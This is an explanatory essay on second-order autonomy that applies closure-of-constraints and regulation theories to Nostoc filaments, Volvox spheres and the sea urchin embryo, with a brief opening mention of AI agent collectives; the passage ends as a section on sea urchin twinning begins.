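# Second-order autonomy in multicellular organisms, insect colonies and AI collectives

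## Closure, regulation and what makes autonomy second-order

In the philosophy of biology, a group of living things has second-order autonomy if it is itself a living thing, meaning that the group makes and controls the conditions of its own existence, as each of its members does. An animal's body is the standard case. Its cells take in food, repair their parts and respond to changes around them, much as free-living cells do, and together they make up an animal that does the same. Philosophers who work with the concept treat the sea urchin as a model of it. Other groups are harder to classify, such as bacteria that grow in chains, algae that grow in hollow spheres, and honey bee colonies, whose workers mostly leave reproduction to a queen. Biologists and philosophers disagree about when such a group is one living thing and when it is only many living things in one place.

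An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools, and agents can affect one another's work through messages or shared files. Whether a set of agents could ever be a self-maintaining unit depends on what we require of such a unit. The most detailed accounts of those requirements come from biology.

In this literature, a system is autonomous when it can produce and control the constraints that keep it in existence, while it exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. This meaning is narrower than the one used in engineering, where a self-driving car counts as autonomous even though it produces none of its own parts.

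### Constraints and closure

The definition of autonomy depends on the term "constraint", which Montévil and Mossio (2015) define formally in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. In a process that turns A into B, a structure C is a constraint at a time scale τ if C affects how B comes about and the aspects of C responsible for that effect stay the same while the process runs. Blood vessels are constraints on oxygen transport because they bring oxygen near every cell, when it would otherwise only diffuse, and their shape does not change in the time the oxygen takes to get there. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, is also a constraint because it binds to the reacting molecule, releases it, and is then as it was before. Fuel is not a constraint, because the process uses it up.

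A constraint is defined relative to a time scale. Over longer periods, blood vessels remodel and enzymes decay, and something has to repair or replace them. C1 depends on C2 when C1 acts as a constraint at one time scale, τ1, and C2, at another time scale, τ2, constrains a process that produces the aspects of C1 that its role as a constraint depends on. Enzymes depend in this way on ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines. A ribosome builds an enzyme and is unchanged by the process, and the enzyme then constrains a reaction of its own. Montévil and Mossio call the dependence direct when the process that C2 constrains is the last step in producing some relevant aspect of C1.

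A set of constraints is closed if each constraint in it depends directly on at least one other in the set, and at least one other in the set depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two closed sets, which keeps two unrelated organisms from counting as one.

An imaginary cell with only three constraints shows how this works. Its membrane holds raw materials together at a concentration at which ribosomes can assemble. The ribosomes build an enzyme. The enzyme catalyses the reaction that makes fresh lipids, the fatty molecules of which the membrane consists. So the ribosomes depend on the membrane, the enzyme on the ribosomes, and the membrane on the enzyme. Every constraint has a source inside the set and is a source for another, and no smaller part of the set closes on its own. (A real cell has far more dependencies than this, and more steps between them.)

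If a poison destroys every copy of the enzyme as soon as it appears, nothing in the set renews the membrane any more, and nothing that lasts in the set depends on the ribosomes. Only the arrow from membrane to ribosomes remains, so the closure has ended. Removing the membrane or the ribosomes would also end it, since each constraint in a ring is the only link between its neighbours. The cell holds together for a while, because the membrane keeps things in until it wears out and the ribosomes work for as long as they last, but nothing replaces them once they are gone.

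The same example explains why closure has to span several time scales. Let the enzyme do its work in a second, the ribosomes in a minute and the membrane in an hour (the figures are invented). For each constraint, take the time scale at which it acts and subtract the time scale of the process that produces it:

- enzyme: 1 − 60 = −59 seconds
- ribosomes: 60 − 3,600 = −3,540 seconds
- membrane: 3,600 − 1 = 3,599 seconds

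The differences add up to zero, as in any ring, because each time scale is added once and subtracted once. None of them can be zero, since nothing can both stay unchanged and be under construction at the same scale, so at least one is positive and at least one is negative. Montévil and Mossio state the general result that a closed set always contains some constraints with slower makers and some with faster ones. The membrane has a faster maker, the enzyme, and seems unchanged over its hour only because the enzyme keeps supplying lipids second by second.

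Real organisms are less brittle than a ring. If the imaginary cell had a second enzyme that could make lipids, it could lose either enzyme and still be closed. A closed set can also depend on things outside it. Montévil and Mossio draw a network of five constraints in which C2, C3 and C4 form the closed set. C5 is outside the set because it contributes to the set but needs nothing from it, as a rock crevice might shelter a cell. C1 is also outside, because it depends on the set but contributes nothing to it.

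They also distinguish closure from ordinary cycles. Water moves from cloud to rain to river to sea and back to cloud, but none of these stages constrains the production of another while remaining unchanged itself. The constraints are the ground and the sun, which the water cycle does not produce.

### What regulation adds

Most of these philosophers think an organism needs more than closure. Montévil and Mossio hold that every organism realises closure, but that a system with closure need not be an organism. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) finds the notion of closure too narrow because it covers how a system produces its parts but leaves out how the system controls its own behaviour.

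Suppose the imaginary cell runs short of food. The enzyme makes fewer lipids, the membrane thins, materials leak away, ribosomes assemble more slowly, and perhaps the whole cell settles into a new balance at a lower rate. No part of the cell is specialised for dealing with shortages. The disturbance travels round the ring until it dies out or the cell dies. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, call this kind of response dynamic stability. They note that corrections take time, and more so in bigger systems, because they have to pass through many local interactions, and that such a network has trouble storing several different responses and producing the one that fits.

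Regulation, in their sense, requires a part of the system that changes how other parts work when conditions change. One of their examples is chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards some chemicals and away from others. A bacterium swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. It runs while they turn counter-clockwise, and tumbles, changing direction, when they turn clockwise. When a change in the chemicals outside activates a receptor, a protein named CheY gains a phosphate group. CheY then detaches from the receptor, binds to the flagellar motor and reverses the rotation.

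CheY's effect on this switch depends on its structure and on whether it carries the phosphate, not on how much of it the cell contains. Metabolism builds the protein and supplies the energy, but whether CheY carries the phosphate at a given moment depends on what the receptor has detected. Bich and colleagues call this dynamic decoupling, meaning that the regulator runs at its own rate and can vary without disrupting the process it regulates.

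Many biologists count feedback inhibition as regulation, but Bich and colleagues classify it as dynamic stability rather than regulation, while granting that it is a borderline case. In feedback inhibition, a product of a chain of reactions builds up and binds to an enzyme early in the chain, slowing it down. The product's concentration determines how strongly it inhibits the enzyme, and the enzyme's rate determines that concentration, so nothing in the loop can vary independently.

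They ask five things of a regulator:

1. The system itself produces it.
2. It is dynamically decoupled from what it regulates.
3. Specific changes inside or outside the system set it off, and not a change in its own concentration.
4. It shifts the system from one working regime to another.
5. The new regime copes with the changed conditions.

A household thermostat does fairly well on this list but fails on production, because the house it regulates doesn't make it. Bich and colleagues note that human designers usually supply the separation between regulator and regulated in artificial systems, whereas an organism has to generate that separation within itself.

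Limits on speed and reliability are a good reason to expect regulation in anything large and complex, but they do not prove that a small closed system without a regulator would have no autonomy at all. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, two of the paper's four authors, had earlier used the phrase "basic autonomy" for self-producing systems that have only simple chemical and spatial controls. The usual example is a theoretical model, the chemoton of the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, in which a metabolic cycle, a set of copying molecules and a membrane keep one another in balance with no regulator among them. This doubt matters less for groups of organisms, because a body of many thousands of cells or a colony of many thousands of insects is large enough that local interactions take long to add up to a response.

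### Second-order in relation to what?

The numbering of orders goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described living things as "autopoietic", or self-making. They called cells first-order systems, multicellular organisms second-order systems and societies of organisms third-order systems. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, also name embryology as an important source of the idea of autonomy. Montévil and Mossio share the aim of Maturana and Varela's theory but object that it never made clear which parts of a system close, or how closure fits with the flow of matter and energy through the system. In 2011, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno applied the idea of levels to autonomy, so the question became whether a multicellular organism, made of autonomous cells, is autonomous too.

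An ant colony is third-order by Maturana and Varela's count, because an ant is already made of cells. It is more useful to count from the members, so from here on a whole has second-order autonomy if both it and its members are autonomous, whatever the members are made of. An insect colony can therefore qualify.

The same literature uses "second-order" in two other ways that are easily confused with second-order autonomy. Bich and colleagues describe regulation as second-order control because it acts on the basic controls that keep a cell going. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, call closure a second-order regime of causation because it arises from constraints that have causal powers of their own. A single bacterium has both regulation and closure, but it lacks second-order autonomy because its parts are not autonomous.

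It is also puzzling how members can stay autonomous inside an autonomous whole. Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure only to the largest identifiable set of mutually dependent constraints. The heart and lungs need each other, for example, but only the whole set of organs is closed. By that rule, a cell would seem to lose its own closure when it became part of a body. They answer that a single cell rarely acts as a constraint on the body. Adding or removing one cell in the wall of a vessel makes a negligible difference to the blood, and the tube that channels the blood exists only at the scale of many cells. Populations of cells, in the form of tissues and organs, exert the body's constraints, whereas the constraints that maintain a cell lie within it, so an observer can still distinguish the cell's closure from the body's closure that contains it.

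A group can lack closure in the strict sense even when its members need one another. Montévil and Mossio imagine a band of people in which some hunt and others cook. Everyone depends on the hunters, but only indirectly, because cooking comes between the hunt and the group's nourishment, so the band lacks strict closure. But this conclusion depends heavily on how finely one divides the steps. Digestion comes after cooking, so the dependence on the cooks seems indirect too. Montévil and Mossio leave a finer description of such cases for later work, so anyone who applies their test to a colony or a team faces the same problem.

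They offer a measure of degree for close partnerships such as symbiosis. Let K(V) be the number of dependencies within a volume of space V, and let V grow until it takes in one partner and then the other. They conjecture that K climbs steeply inside an organism and levels off at its edge, so that each partner appears as a separate peak in the rate of increase, even if the two share some functions. They also conjecture that a film of bacteria would score lower than a single bacterium or an animal. The procedure has only been worked through on a toy example in their paper, but it gives a meaning to the statement that a group is autonomous "to a degree".

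### Two accounts of what an individual is

Mossio and colleagues distinguish explaining how a thing came to be from analysing what it is doing now, and the organizational account of individuality does the latter. On this account, closure and regulation make something an organism, whatever its evolutionary history. A mule normally leaves no descendants, but it is as much an organism as a horse is. Mossio and colleagues trace this conception of an organism to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* of 1790, where the parts of an organism produce one another and each exists for the sake of the others and the whole. To find out whether a group qualifies, one looks at which structures it makes, what those structures channel, and what changes when conditions change.

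The evolutionary account holds that something is an individual if natural selection acts on it as a unit. For groups, this means that they vary, that new groups inherit the variations of the groups they come from, and that these variations cause some groups to leave more descendant groups than others. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry shaped much of the present approach in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which describes the history of life as a series of steps in which units that once reproduced alone came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. At every step, selection also acts among the members, so a defector, a member that gains for itself at the cost of the whole, tends to spread through the group unless something stops it. Cancer cells and worker bees that lay their own eggs are both defectors. Evolutionary biologists therefore look for mechanisms that suppress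 defectors, including policing, in which other members take away what a defector has gained.

Most animals pass both tests. The accounts disagree about cases such as a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome, which spreads by selection but maintains nothing. They also differ in what they explain about groups. An organizational analysis describes how the parts of a whole keep one another going, but it explains little about why the arrangement survives when some parts would do better by exploiting it. For example, a small tumour draws on blood vessels that the rest of the body maintains and gives nothing in return. The body is still closed and still regulates itself at that stage, even though the tumour may kill it.

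### Does closure admit too much?

In papers from 2017 and 2019, the philosopher Justin Garson argued that organizational theories of function are far too liberal. On these theories, a part has a function because what it does helps to keep the system going. Garson imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. Knocking out the scientists keeps the leak going, but nobody would want to call this a biological function. Panic disorder is a more awkward example for these theories. Each attack leaves a person more nervous and more prone to the next one, so the attacks help to maintain the disorder and would count as functional on a theory based only on persistence.

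The gas leak is a weak counterexample to closure as Montévil and Mossio define it. The hole in the pipe constrains the flow of gas, but the leak builds no other constraint that in turn rebuilds the hole. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, had already argued that a circular process is not enough for self-determination, and that living systems need a network of constraints that depend on one another. Panic attacks do happen inside a closed system, but that system is the whole person, and under the rule about the largest set the cycle of attacks has no closure of its own. One can then call the disorder a failure of regulation, since the nervous system raises an alarm when there is no danger.

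Another reply treats closure as a general model rather than a definition to be defended against counterexamples. It compares closure to the idealised heat engine of the French physicist Sadi Carnot, which nobody meant to build but which helped people understand real engines. General models always fit some cases that their users do not care about. On this view, closure should be judged by whether it helps researchers build more specific models and design better experiments, and it has some record of doing so. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto used it to model how mammary cells organise in a three-dimensional culture.

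That is a fair defence of closure as a research tool, but it helps less in judging a particular colony or set of AI agents, because a model can guide experiments on tissue very well and still classify unfamiliar cases badly. Garson's charge still applies to such cases. Anyone who applies closure beyond the cases for which biologists developed it needs further conditions, and has to check each of them against the details of the case.

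### Four requirements

Four conditions can serve that purpose: mutual dependence, collective constraints, decoupled regulation and the suppression of defectors. The first three come from the organizational literature and the fourth from the evolutionary literature. This is a working list, and no author presents it as the official definition of second-order autonomy. A group may meet each condition fully, partly or not at all.

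1. Mutual dependence of specialized members. The members do different kinds of work, and each kind relies on the others for its continued existence. Members that merely do better together do not meet this condition.

2. Constraints made by the collective. The group produces and repairs structures that channel what its members do and that no member could make alone, as many cells together form a blood vessel. If someone outside the group supplies all such structures, the condition fails, however much the members rely on them.

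3. Decoupled regulation. Some part of the group, which the group itself has produced, changes how members work when conditions change, and it can vary without disrupting the work that it regulates. Adjustments that only spread from neighbour to neighbour count as dynamic stability.

4. Suppression of defectors. Something in the group prevents members from gaining at the cost of the whole, or removes the gain, reliably enough for the other three conditions to go on holding.

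## Nostoc filaments and Volvox spheres, two cell groups that fall short

Many groups of cells divide labour and hold together, but far fewer control how their own members develop. In *Autonomy as a property that characterizes organisms among other multicellular systems*, Arnellos, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2013) used this difference to decide which groups of cells are autonomous as wholes. They compared *Nostoc punctiforme* (a bacterium that grows in chains), *Volvox carteri* (a green alga that grows in spheres) and the purple sea urchin, and concluded that only the sea urchin is autonomous in this sense.

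Arnellos and colleagues chose groups whose cells are genetically uniform and hold together well, so all three look like plausible organisms from the outside. The choice also holds constant the potential for conflict, a factor evolutionary biologists often appeal to, because cells with the same genes have little to gain by exploiting one another. Arnellos and colleagues think that little potential for conflict is not enough to make a group an organism, since the group can still be poorly integrated. If it were enough, all three would qualify. Uniform genes also simplify the question about development. If two cells with the same genes turn out differently, the difference must come from how each cell uses those genes, and one can then ask what determines that use.

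Arnellos and colleagues judge whether a group of cells is autonomous by the signals that pass between the cells. They count a signal as functional for the whole group if the group produces it and it makes cells differentiate into types that help build and maintain the group. In their view, an autonomous group needs several kinds of these signals, some of which control the production of others. The signals must also be dynamically decoupled from the metabolism of the cells they act on.

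### How Nostoc spaces its nitrogen-fixing cells

*Nostoc punctiforme* is a cyanobacterium, a bacterium that photosynthesises and releases oxygen as plants do. It also needs nitrogen in a usable form, such as ammonia. When this runs short, it can make its own from nitrogen gas, but oxygen disables nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes the gas into ammonia. *Cellular differentiation in the cyanobacterium Nostoc punctiforme* (Meeks, Campbell and colleagues, 2002) describes heterocysts as the evolutionary solution to this problem. A heterocyst is a cell with a thick envelope that has stopped releasing oxygen and fixes nitrogen for its neighbours. It never divides again. About 8% of the cells in a filament become heterocysts, and the others, called vegetative cells, go on photosynthesising and dividing.

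Much of the evidence on how this works comes from a related strain, PCC 7120, which biologists classify under both *Nostoc* and *Anabaena*, and from other species of *Anabaena*. *Anabaena, a multicellular model for cyanobacterial cell biology and biotechnology* (Flores, Luque and López-Igual, 2026) reviews the experiments showing that the two cell types exchange carbon and nitrogen. Researchers gave filaments radioactive carbonate for three or four minutes in the light, and at first found the label only in vegetative cells. After three to four hours in the dark, it was abundant in the heterocysts too. Labelled nitrogen gas moved the other way, from heterocysts into vegetative cells. The carbon probably travels mainly as sucrose, and the nitrogen as glutamine and a molecule made of two amino acids. When nitrogen gas is the only source of nitrogen, neither cell type can do without the other,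 so the filament meets the requirement of mutual dependence.

Heterocysts appear at fairly regular intervals. In PCC 7120 there is one for every 10 to 12 vegetative cells, according to Xu, Risoul and colleagues (2020), in *HetL, HetR and PatS form a reaction-diffusion system to control pattern formation*. Two molecules do most of the spacing. HetR is a protein that stays in the cell that makes it and switches on the genes for becoming a heterocyst. PatS is a much smaller molecule, a peptide, whose active fragment spreads to neighbouring cells and blocks HetR there. The pattern forms in five steps:

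1. Usable nitrogen runs out. Every cell in the filament detects the shortage, but only cells at a suitable stage of their life cycle respond by making HetR.
2. HetR increases its own production, so a cell with slightly more of it than its neighbours pulls ahead.
3. HetR also switches on production of PatS, which moves into the cells on either side.
4. In those cells PatS keeps HetR from binding to DNA, and they go back to being ordinary vegetative cells. The cell that makes PatS escapes its effect because another protein, HetL, shields its HetR.
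5. Further along the filament there is too little PatS to block HetR, and another heterocyst can form.

The same mechanism adds heterocysts as the filament grows. Suppose that PatS stands at 32 units in the cell next to a heterocyst and halves with each further cell, and that a cell stays vegetative if it receives at least 2 units in total. (These figures are invented to match the observed spacing.) With ten vegetative cells between two heterocysts, the middle two each receive 2 units from the nearer heterocyst and 1 from the farther one, so they stay vegetative. With twelve, the middle two each receive only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 units and can differentiate, while the cells next to them receive 2.25 and stay vegetative.

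*Robust stochastic Turing patterns in the development of a one-dimensional cyanobacterial organism* documents the next step, the selection of one cell from two candidates, with images taken 90 minutes apart. The gene for HetR becomes more active in two adjacent cells near the middle of the gap, and one of them then inhibits the other. Photosynthesis begins to decline in the future heterocyst only after that.

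### One signal, closely tied to growth

PatS meets Arnellos and colleagues' standard for a collective constraint, since cells of the filament make it and it shapes what other cells become. They object that it is the only one. As far as they could find, the cells that PatS suppresses do not produce a signal of their own that alters the heterocyst or any other cell. The influence stops after one step, which is enough to space out the heterocysts but not to build further cell types on top of them. *N. punctiforme* can also form spore-like resting cells and short gliding filaments, but Arnellos and colleagues leave these out because environmental conditions trigger them, apparently without signals between cells.

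They also argue that development in the filament is still tied to growth. A cell can respond to the shortage only at certain stages of its life cycle, and once it becomes a heterocyst it can no longer divide. After the heterocysts start to work, the growth of the whole filament lags by 24 hours, and genes for growth and division are less active. So the filament cannot change its pattern of cell types without also changing how its cells grow and divide.

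Later evidence mostly supports them on this point. Flores and colleagues report that heterocysts had trouble forming when researchers made PCC 7120 produce a protein that blocks cell division, and that several proteins that commit a cell to becoming a heterocyst interact with the division machinery. The link to the nitrogen trade is looser, because the first pattern appears before any heterocyst has begun to fix nitrogen, so the nitrogen that heterocysts supply cannot set it. That nitrogen does seem to matter at some stage, since Yoon and Golden (2001), in *PatS and Products of Nitrogen Fixation Control Heterocyst Pattern*, concluded that both PatS and the products of fixation control the spacing.

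PatS also does badly on Bich and colleagues' test for regulators. Unlike CheY, the switch in their bacterial example, PatS acts through its concentration. HetR determines how much PatS there is, and PatS determines how active HetR can be in the next cell. This loop resembles the feedback inhibition that Bich and colleagues exclude. On this test, the pattern is self-organized, meaning that global order arises from local interactions without a separate level of control. However, this is not a decisive reason to exclude PatS, because many signals in animal embryos also work by concentration. A better reason is that no further signals depend on PatS.

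### How size decides a cell's fate in Volvox

An adult *Volvox carteri* is a sphere of jelly with about 2,000 small body cells near its surface and 16 large germ cells inside. Each body cell has two flagella, which beat to move the sphere towards light. The germ cells cannot swim. Each one grows and then divides to form a new sphere.

An embryo goes through 11 rounds of division. The first five are equal and produce 32 cells. In the sixth, 16 of these cells divide unequally, each into a large cell and a small one, while the other 16 divide equally, leaving 16 large cells and 48 small ones. Each large cell splits off another small cell in each of the next two rounds and then stops dividing. The small cells divide in every round, so there are 112 of them after seven rounds, 240 after eight and 1,920 after 11, usually given as about 2,000.

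At this stage the cells differ only in size, and the large ones have about 30 times the volume of the small ones. Cells less than 8 micrometres across become body cells, and larger cells become germ cells. Size alone determines which type a cell becomes, because a large enough cell becomes a germ cell even if its contents would normally have ended up in body cells. When Arnellos and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how a cell's size switches on one programme or the other.

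A gene called regA then keeps the body cells from turning into germ cells. In body cells, it represses the production of chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis. With so few chloroplasts, the cell never grows large enough to divide. If a mutation disables regA, the small cells develop flagella as usual but later turn into germ cells and reproduce. A single gene inside each body cell therefore keeps the two types separate, and nothing in the rest of the sphere makes up for its loss.

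*Volvox* does worse than *Nostoc* on signals, because no cell in the embryo produces anything comparable to PatS. Thin bridges of cytoplasm link the embryo's cells for a time and help the body cells face the right way, but they play no known part in deciding which cells become germ cells. Arnellos and colleagues conclude that the two cell types develop independently of any constraining signals from other cells.

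The cells of *Volvox* also depend on each other less than it first appears. The germ cells rely on the body cells to carry them to the light, but the body cells photosynthesise for themselves and get nothing obvious from the germ cells during their lifetime, although they came from a germ cell of the previous generation. In a *Nostoc* filament, by contrast, each cell type feeds the other from day to day.

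### Is Volvox an individual all the same?

Evolutionary biologists tend to see *Volvox* very differently. Richard Michod, one of the biologists most closely associated with this view, holds that a group of cells becomes an individual when germ and body cells separate. To illustrate his reasoning, we can treat fitness as survival multiplied by reproduction, each scored from 0 to 1. If two unspecialised cells each score 0.4 on both, each has a fitness of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 alone. If their contributions add up within a pair, the pair has a fitness of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose one cell scores 1 for survival and 0 for reproduction, like a body cell, and the other scores 0 and 1, like a germ cell. Each has a fitness of zero alone, but the pair has a fitness of 1 × 1 = 1. All the fitness now belongs to the group, because neither cell can both survive and reproduce without the other.

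In a 2010 review, Henry Folse and Joan Roughgarden called this the export of fitness. They also looked for aligned interests among the members and for adaptations of the group as a whole. *Volvox* fits these criteria well. All the cells of a sphere descend from one germ cell, so their interests coincide, and the arrangement of body cells around the sphere looks like an adaptation for swimming. *Co-option during the evolution of multicellular and developmental complexity* (2016) accordingly places *Volvox* among "complex multicellular individuals". *Further Development 24.5.1*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, counts *Volvox* among the simplest organisms in which death is a regular and genetically regulated part of life.

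The organizational reply is that export of fitness describes what the members have given up but leaves open how the group builds and maintains itself. Selection can favour spheres with a strict separation of germ and body cells even if every cell just follows its own programme. A heterocyst cannot divide, so it has exported its fitness as a *Volvox* body cell has, and anyone who uses export of fitness as the only criterion should also accept the *Nostoc* filament as an individual. Flores and colleagues would probably accept this, since they write that the formation of heterocysts "creates a truly multicellular organism".

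Arnellos and colleagues also argue, following Michod and his colleague Aurora Nedelcu, that *Volvox* has little room to evolve more cell types, because each of its cells either never divides or divides only to make a new sphere. This argument has some force, but it concerns the future of a lineage. A *Volvox* sphere could be an organism now even if its lineage never evolves a third cell type, just as a mule is an organism even though it is usually sterile.

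They overreach when they say that groups without an overall control system are not integrated as units of selection. *Volvox* spheres vary, each grows from a single germ cell that passes on its parent's variations, and some leave more descendants than others, which is enough for natural selection to act on them. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, that a group of cells can be a unit of selection without regulating its own development.

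### What later work found about signals

Both groups were judged to fall short because nobody had found the relevant signals in them by 2013. Biologists had by then described the regulatory network of the sea urchin embryo in more detail than that of any other embryo, so some of the contrast could have come from how closely people had looked. Meeks and Elhai (2002) had already taken a different view of *Nostoc*, writing in *Regulation of Cellular Differentiation in Filamentous Cyanobacteria* that some filaments "generate signals that direct their own multicellular development".

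Research on PCC 7120 has since shown that PatS acts alongside at least two other inhibitors: PatX, whose role overlaps with that of PatS, and HetN, which helps maintain the pattern once it exists. *Inactivation of Three RG(S/T)GR Pentapeptide-Containing Negative Regulators of HetR* reports that disabling all three leads to lethal differentiation. But all three contain nearly the same short sequence of amino acids, and all act by blocking HetR. They seem to be three versions of one constraint, used at partly different times, rather than the branching set of signals that Arnellos and colleagues have in mind.

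The way PatX becomes active is harder to fit with their account. Xu, Scholivet and colleagues (2025), in *Co-option of an ancestral peptidase controls developmental patterning in multicellular cyanobacteria*, showed that an enzyme called PatP cuts PatX to release the active fragment. After 48 hours without usable nitrogen, heterocysts made up 9% of the cells in normal filaments, 12% in filaments without PatS, and 37% in filaments lacking both PatS and PatP. Vegetative cells make PatP and far outnumber heterocysts, so Xu and colleagues expect them to supply most of the enzyme. If so, the suppressed cells help make the signal that suppresses them, and the two cell types influence each other.

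PatP's cutting of PatX is a small step towards what Arnellos and colleagues require. It produces more of an inhibitor that acts on the same switch, and does not start a new signal with a different effect. PatP is also an old enzyme that most single-celled cyanobacteria have. Xu and colleagues did not measure where the PatP that cuts PatX comes from, and they identified the cutting sites in *E. coli*, not in *Nostoc*.

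The channels between the cells may matter more. Flores and colleagues describe tubes called septal junctions that pass through the wall between neighbouring cells and let small molecules diffuse along the filament. At least 22 proteins affect how they form. The junctions can open and close, and more cells communicate when the filament depends on nitrogen gas than when usable nitrogen is plentiful. In a mutant with defects in three of these proteins, the cells' daily rhythms are less synchronised.

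These junctions are a good candidate for a constraint made by the collective, since a single cell has no neighbour to connect to. They also change with conditions, which is at least a beginning of regulation. Arnellos and colleagues could answer that they are interested in structures that steer cells into different types, and that the junctions mainly carry food. But the junctions may also help steer cells into different types, because some researchers think PatS reaches neighbouring cells through junctions of this kind. *Nostoc* therefore seems to be a partial case, with mutual dependence and some collective constraints but little regulation of development that could vary independently of growth.

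In *Volvox*, the jelly that holds the cells is the obvious collective constraint, but it does not meet the requirement of regulation. The body cells secrete it, and it makes up more than 99% of the adult's volume. The University of Cambridge's *Glowing algae reveal the geometry of life* reports on a study that revealed the jelly's structure, including the separate compartments around the body cells. Joint swimming depends on the jelly keeping each cell in position, because each body cell responds to the light it detects itself and has no known direct communication with the others. However, the adult cannot rearrange its cells when conditions change, and the jelly has no known role in determining which cells become germ cells.

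One signal in *Volvox* does alter development. After a heat shock, body cells release a protein called the sexual inducer. Germ cells exposed to it produce embryos whose unequal divisions come at a different stage, and these embryos grow into spheres with eggs or sperm. This is a fairly serious exception to the claim that development in *Volvox* is independent of signals from other cells, because the cells that make the protein are not the ones whose development it changes. But the protein also travels through the water to other spheres, and it changes the next generation without adjusting the sphere that already exists, so it coordinates reproduction across a population at least as much as it regulates any one *Volvox*.

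## The sea urchin embryo, where signals between cells steer development

The purple sea urchin, *Strongylocentrotus purpuratus*, develops through a long series of signals between cells, and many of these signals trigger others. In *Nostoc*, by contrast, the signal that spaces the heterocysts triggers no further signals, and in *Volvox* a cell's size determines what it becomes. Arnellos and colleagues base their argument for second-order autonomy on this difference.

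### From egg to larva in three days

The fertilized egg divides for almost nine hours. After four rounds of division there are 16 cells, in three sizes. Eight middle-sized cells make up the top half of the embryo and mostly become its outer skin. Four large cells lie below them, and their descendants include the gut. Four small cells, called micromeres, lie at the bottom. The micromeres divide unequally once more, and their larger daughters give rise to the skeleton.

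At about 18 hours the embryo is a hollow ball of cells, a blastula, and hatches from the membrane around it. At 24 hours the skeleton-forming cells start to leave the wall of the ball and move into the cavity. Gastrulation, in which part of the wall folds inwards to make the gut, begins at 27 to 30 hours. By then the embryo has separate groups of cells for the skeleton, the front and back of the gut, the skin, and the rest of the mesoderm. The mesoderm is the middle layer, which produces muscle and pigment cells, among others. After about three days the embryo is a pluteus, a free-swimming larva with five major tissues.

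### How Delta makes pigment cells

Pigment cells and part of the gut come from the same ring of cells, just above the skeleton-forming ones. *Robustness and Accuracy in Sea Urchin Developmental Gene Regulatory Networks* (Ben-Tabou de-Leon, 2016) describes how the two separate. The skeleton-forming cells produce a protein called Delta, which acts only on the cells they touch. In those cells it switches on a gene called *gcm*. The protein made from *gcm* switches on a second gene, *gataE*. The protein made from *gataE* switches on a third, *six1/2*, and its protein switches on *gcm* again. Once this loop is running, the cell no longer needs Delta.

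At 12 hours the ring is a single tier of cells. These cells then divide, and by 15 hours only some of the daughters still touch the skeleton-forming cells. Those daughters keep *gcm* active and become pigment cells. The others lose the signal before the loop is established, so their *gcm* turns off and they form gut. By 20 hours the future pigment cells have stopped receiving Delta too, but the loop keeps their three genes on.

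Suppose the loop needs five hours of Delta before it can sustain itself (an invented figure). A cell in contact from hour 12 to hour 20 gets eight hours and stays on course to become a pigment cell. A cell that loses contact at hour 15 gets only three, and its *gcm* expression fades. Ben-Tabou de-Leon proposes that loops of several genes are common in embryos because they filter out weak or brief signals better than a single gene that activates itself. Mathematical models support this, but it remains a proposal.

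### Signals that lead to other signals

Arnellos and colleagues find three properties in the sea urchin's signals. The first is that signals affect other signals as well as the fates of cells. For example, a signal called Nodal switches on ventral genes in cells on the ventral (belly) side of the embryo, and also makes these cells produce two more molecules, BMP2/4 and Chordin. BMP2/4 is a signal for dorsal (back) development, but Chordin blocks it on the ventral side, so it takes effect only on the dorsal side. There it switches on a set of dorsal genes, which then keep one another active. *BMP signaling regulates dorsal skeletal growth in the sea urchin embryo* reports that this signal later affects the skeleton as well.

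The second property is that the signals combine in different ways. Delta helps to separate the mesoderm from the gut, but the resulting cell type also depends on position. *The Evolution of Biomineralization through the Co-Option of Organic Scaffold Forming Networks* reports that dorsal mesoderm produces pigment cells and ventral mesoderm produces cells that resemble blood cells. Both types belong to the larva's immune system. *Reciprocal Signaling between the Ectoderm and a Mesendodermal Left-Right Organizer* reports that Delta also helps to make the left side of the body different from the right. A few signals can specify many kinds of cell when they are combined. Two signals, each present or absent, give four combinations, and three give eight.

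The third property is that the signals are dynamically decoupled from the metabolism and reproduction of the cells they act on. Arnellos and colleagues base their argument for this partly on the different time scales of a signal and its effects. Delta fits this well, because the pigment genes stay on after the signal has ended. But this shows only that the cell's state has become independent of the signal, not that the signal is independent of growth and division. Experiments on damaged embryos provide better evidence about that.

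Arnellos and colleagues explain why such signals make the whole embryo autonomous by comparing them to the enzymes in a single cell. Metabolism produces enzymes, which in turn control metabolism. Similarly, interactions between cells in the embryo produce signals that control how the cells develop and which signals they produce next. No cell could do this alone, because the effects of Delta and BMP2/4 depend on the cells' positions relative to one another.

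Some of the embryo's regulators are molecules that the mother left in the egg, and these start the process. *The evolution of a new cell type was associated with competition* describes how these maternal factors commit the skeleton-forming cells to their fate without any signal from other cells. Later, VEGF3, a signal from the outer layer, influences how the committed cells migrate and build the skeleton. The maternal contribution weakens the claim of self-production only a little, since every organism starts with parts that a parent made. Even a bacterium inherits its first enzymes and membrane. The embryo still has to take over production, and it is making its own Delta within the first day.

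### Two larvae from one embryo

In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could develop into a complete animal. Cells from the four-cell stage could do the same. In *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-cell experiment in a Japanese species, *Hemicentrotus pulcherrimus*, and followed what happened inside the halves.

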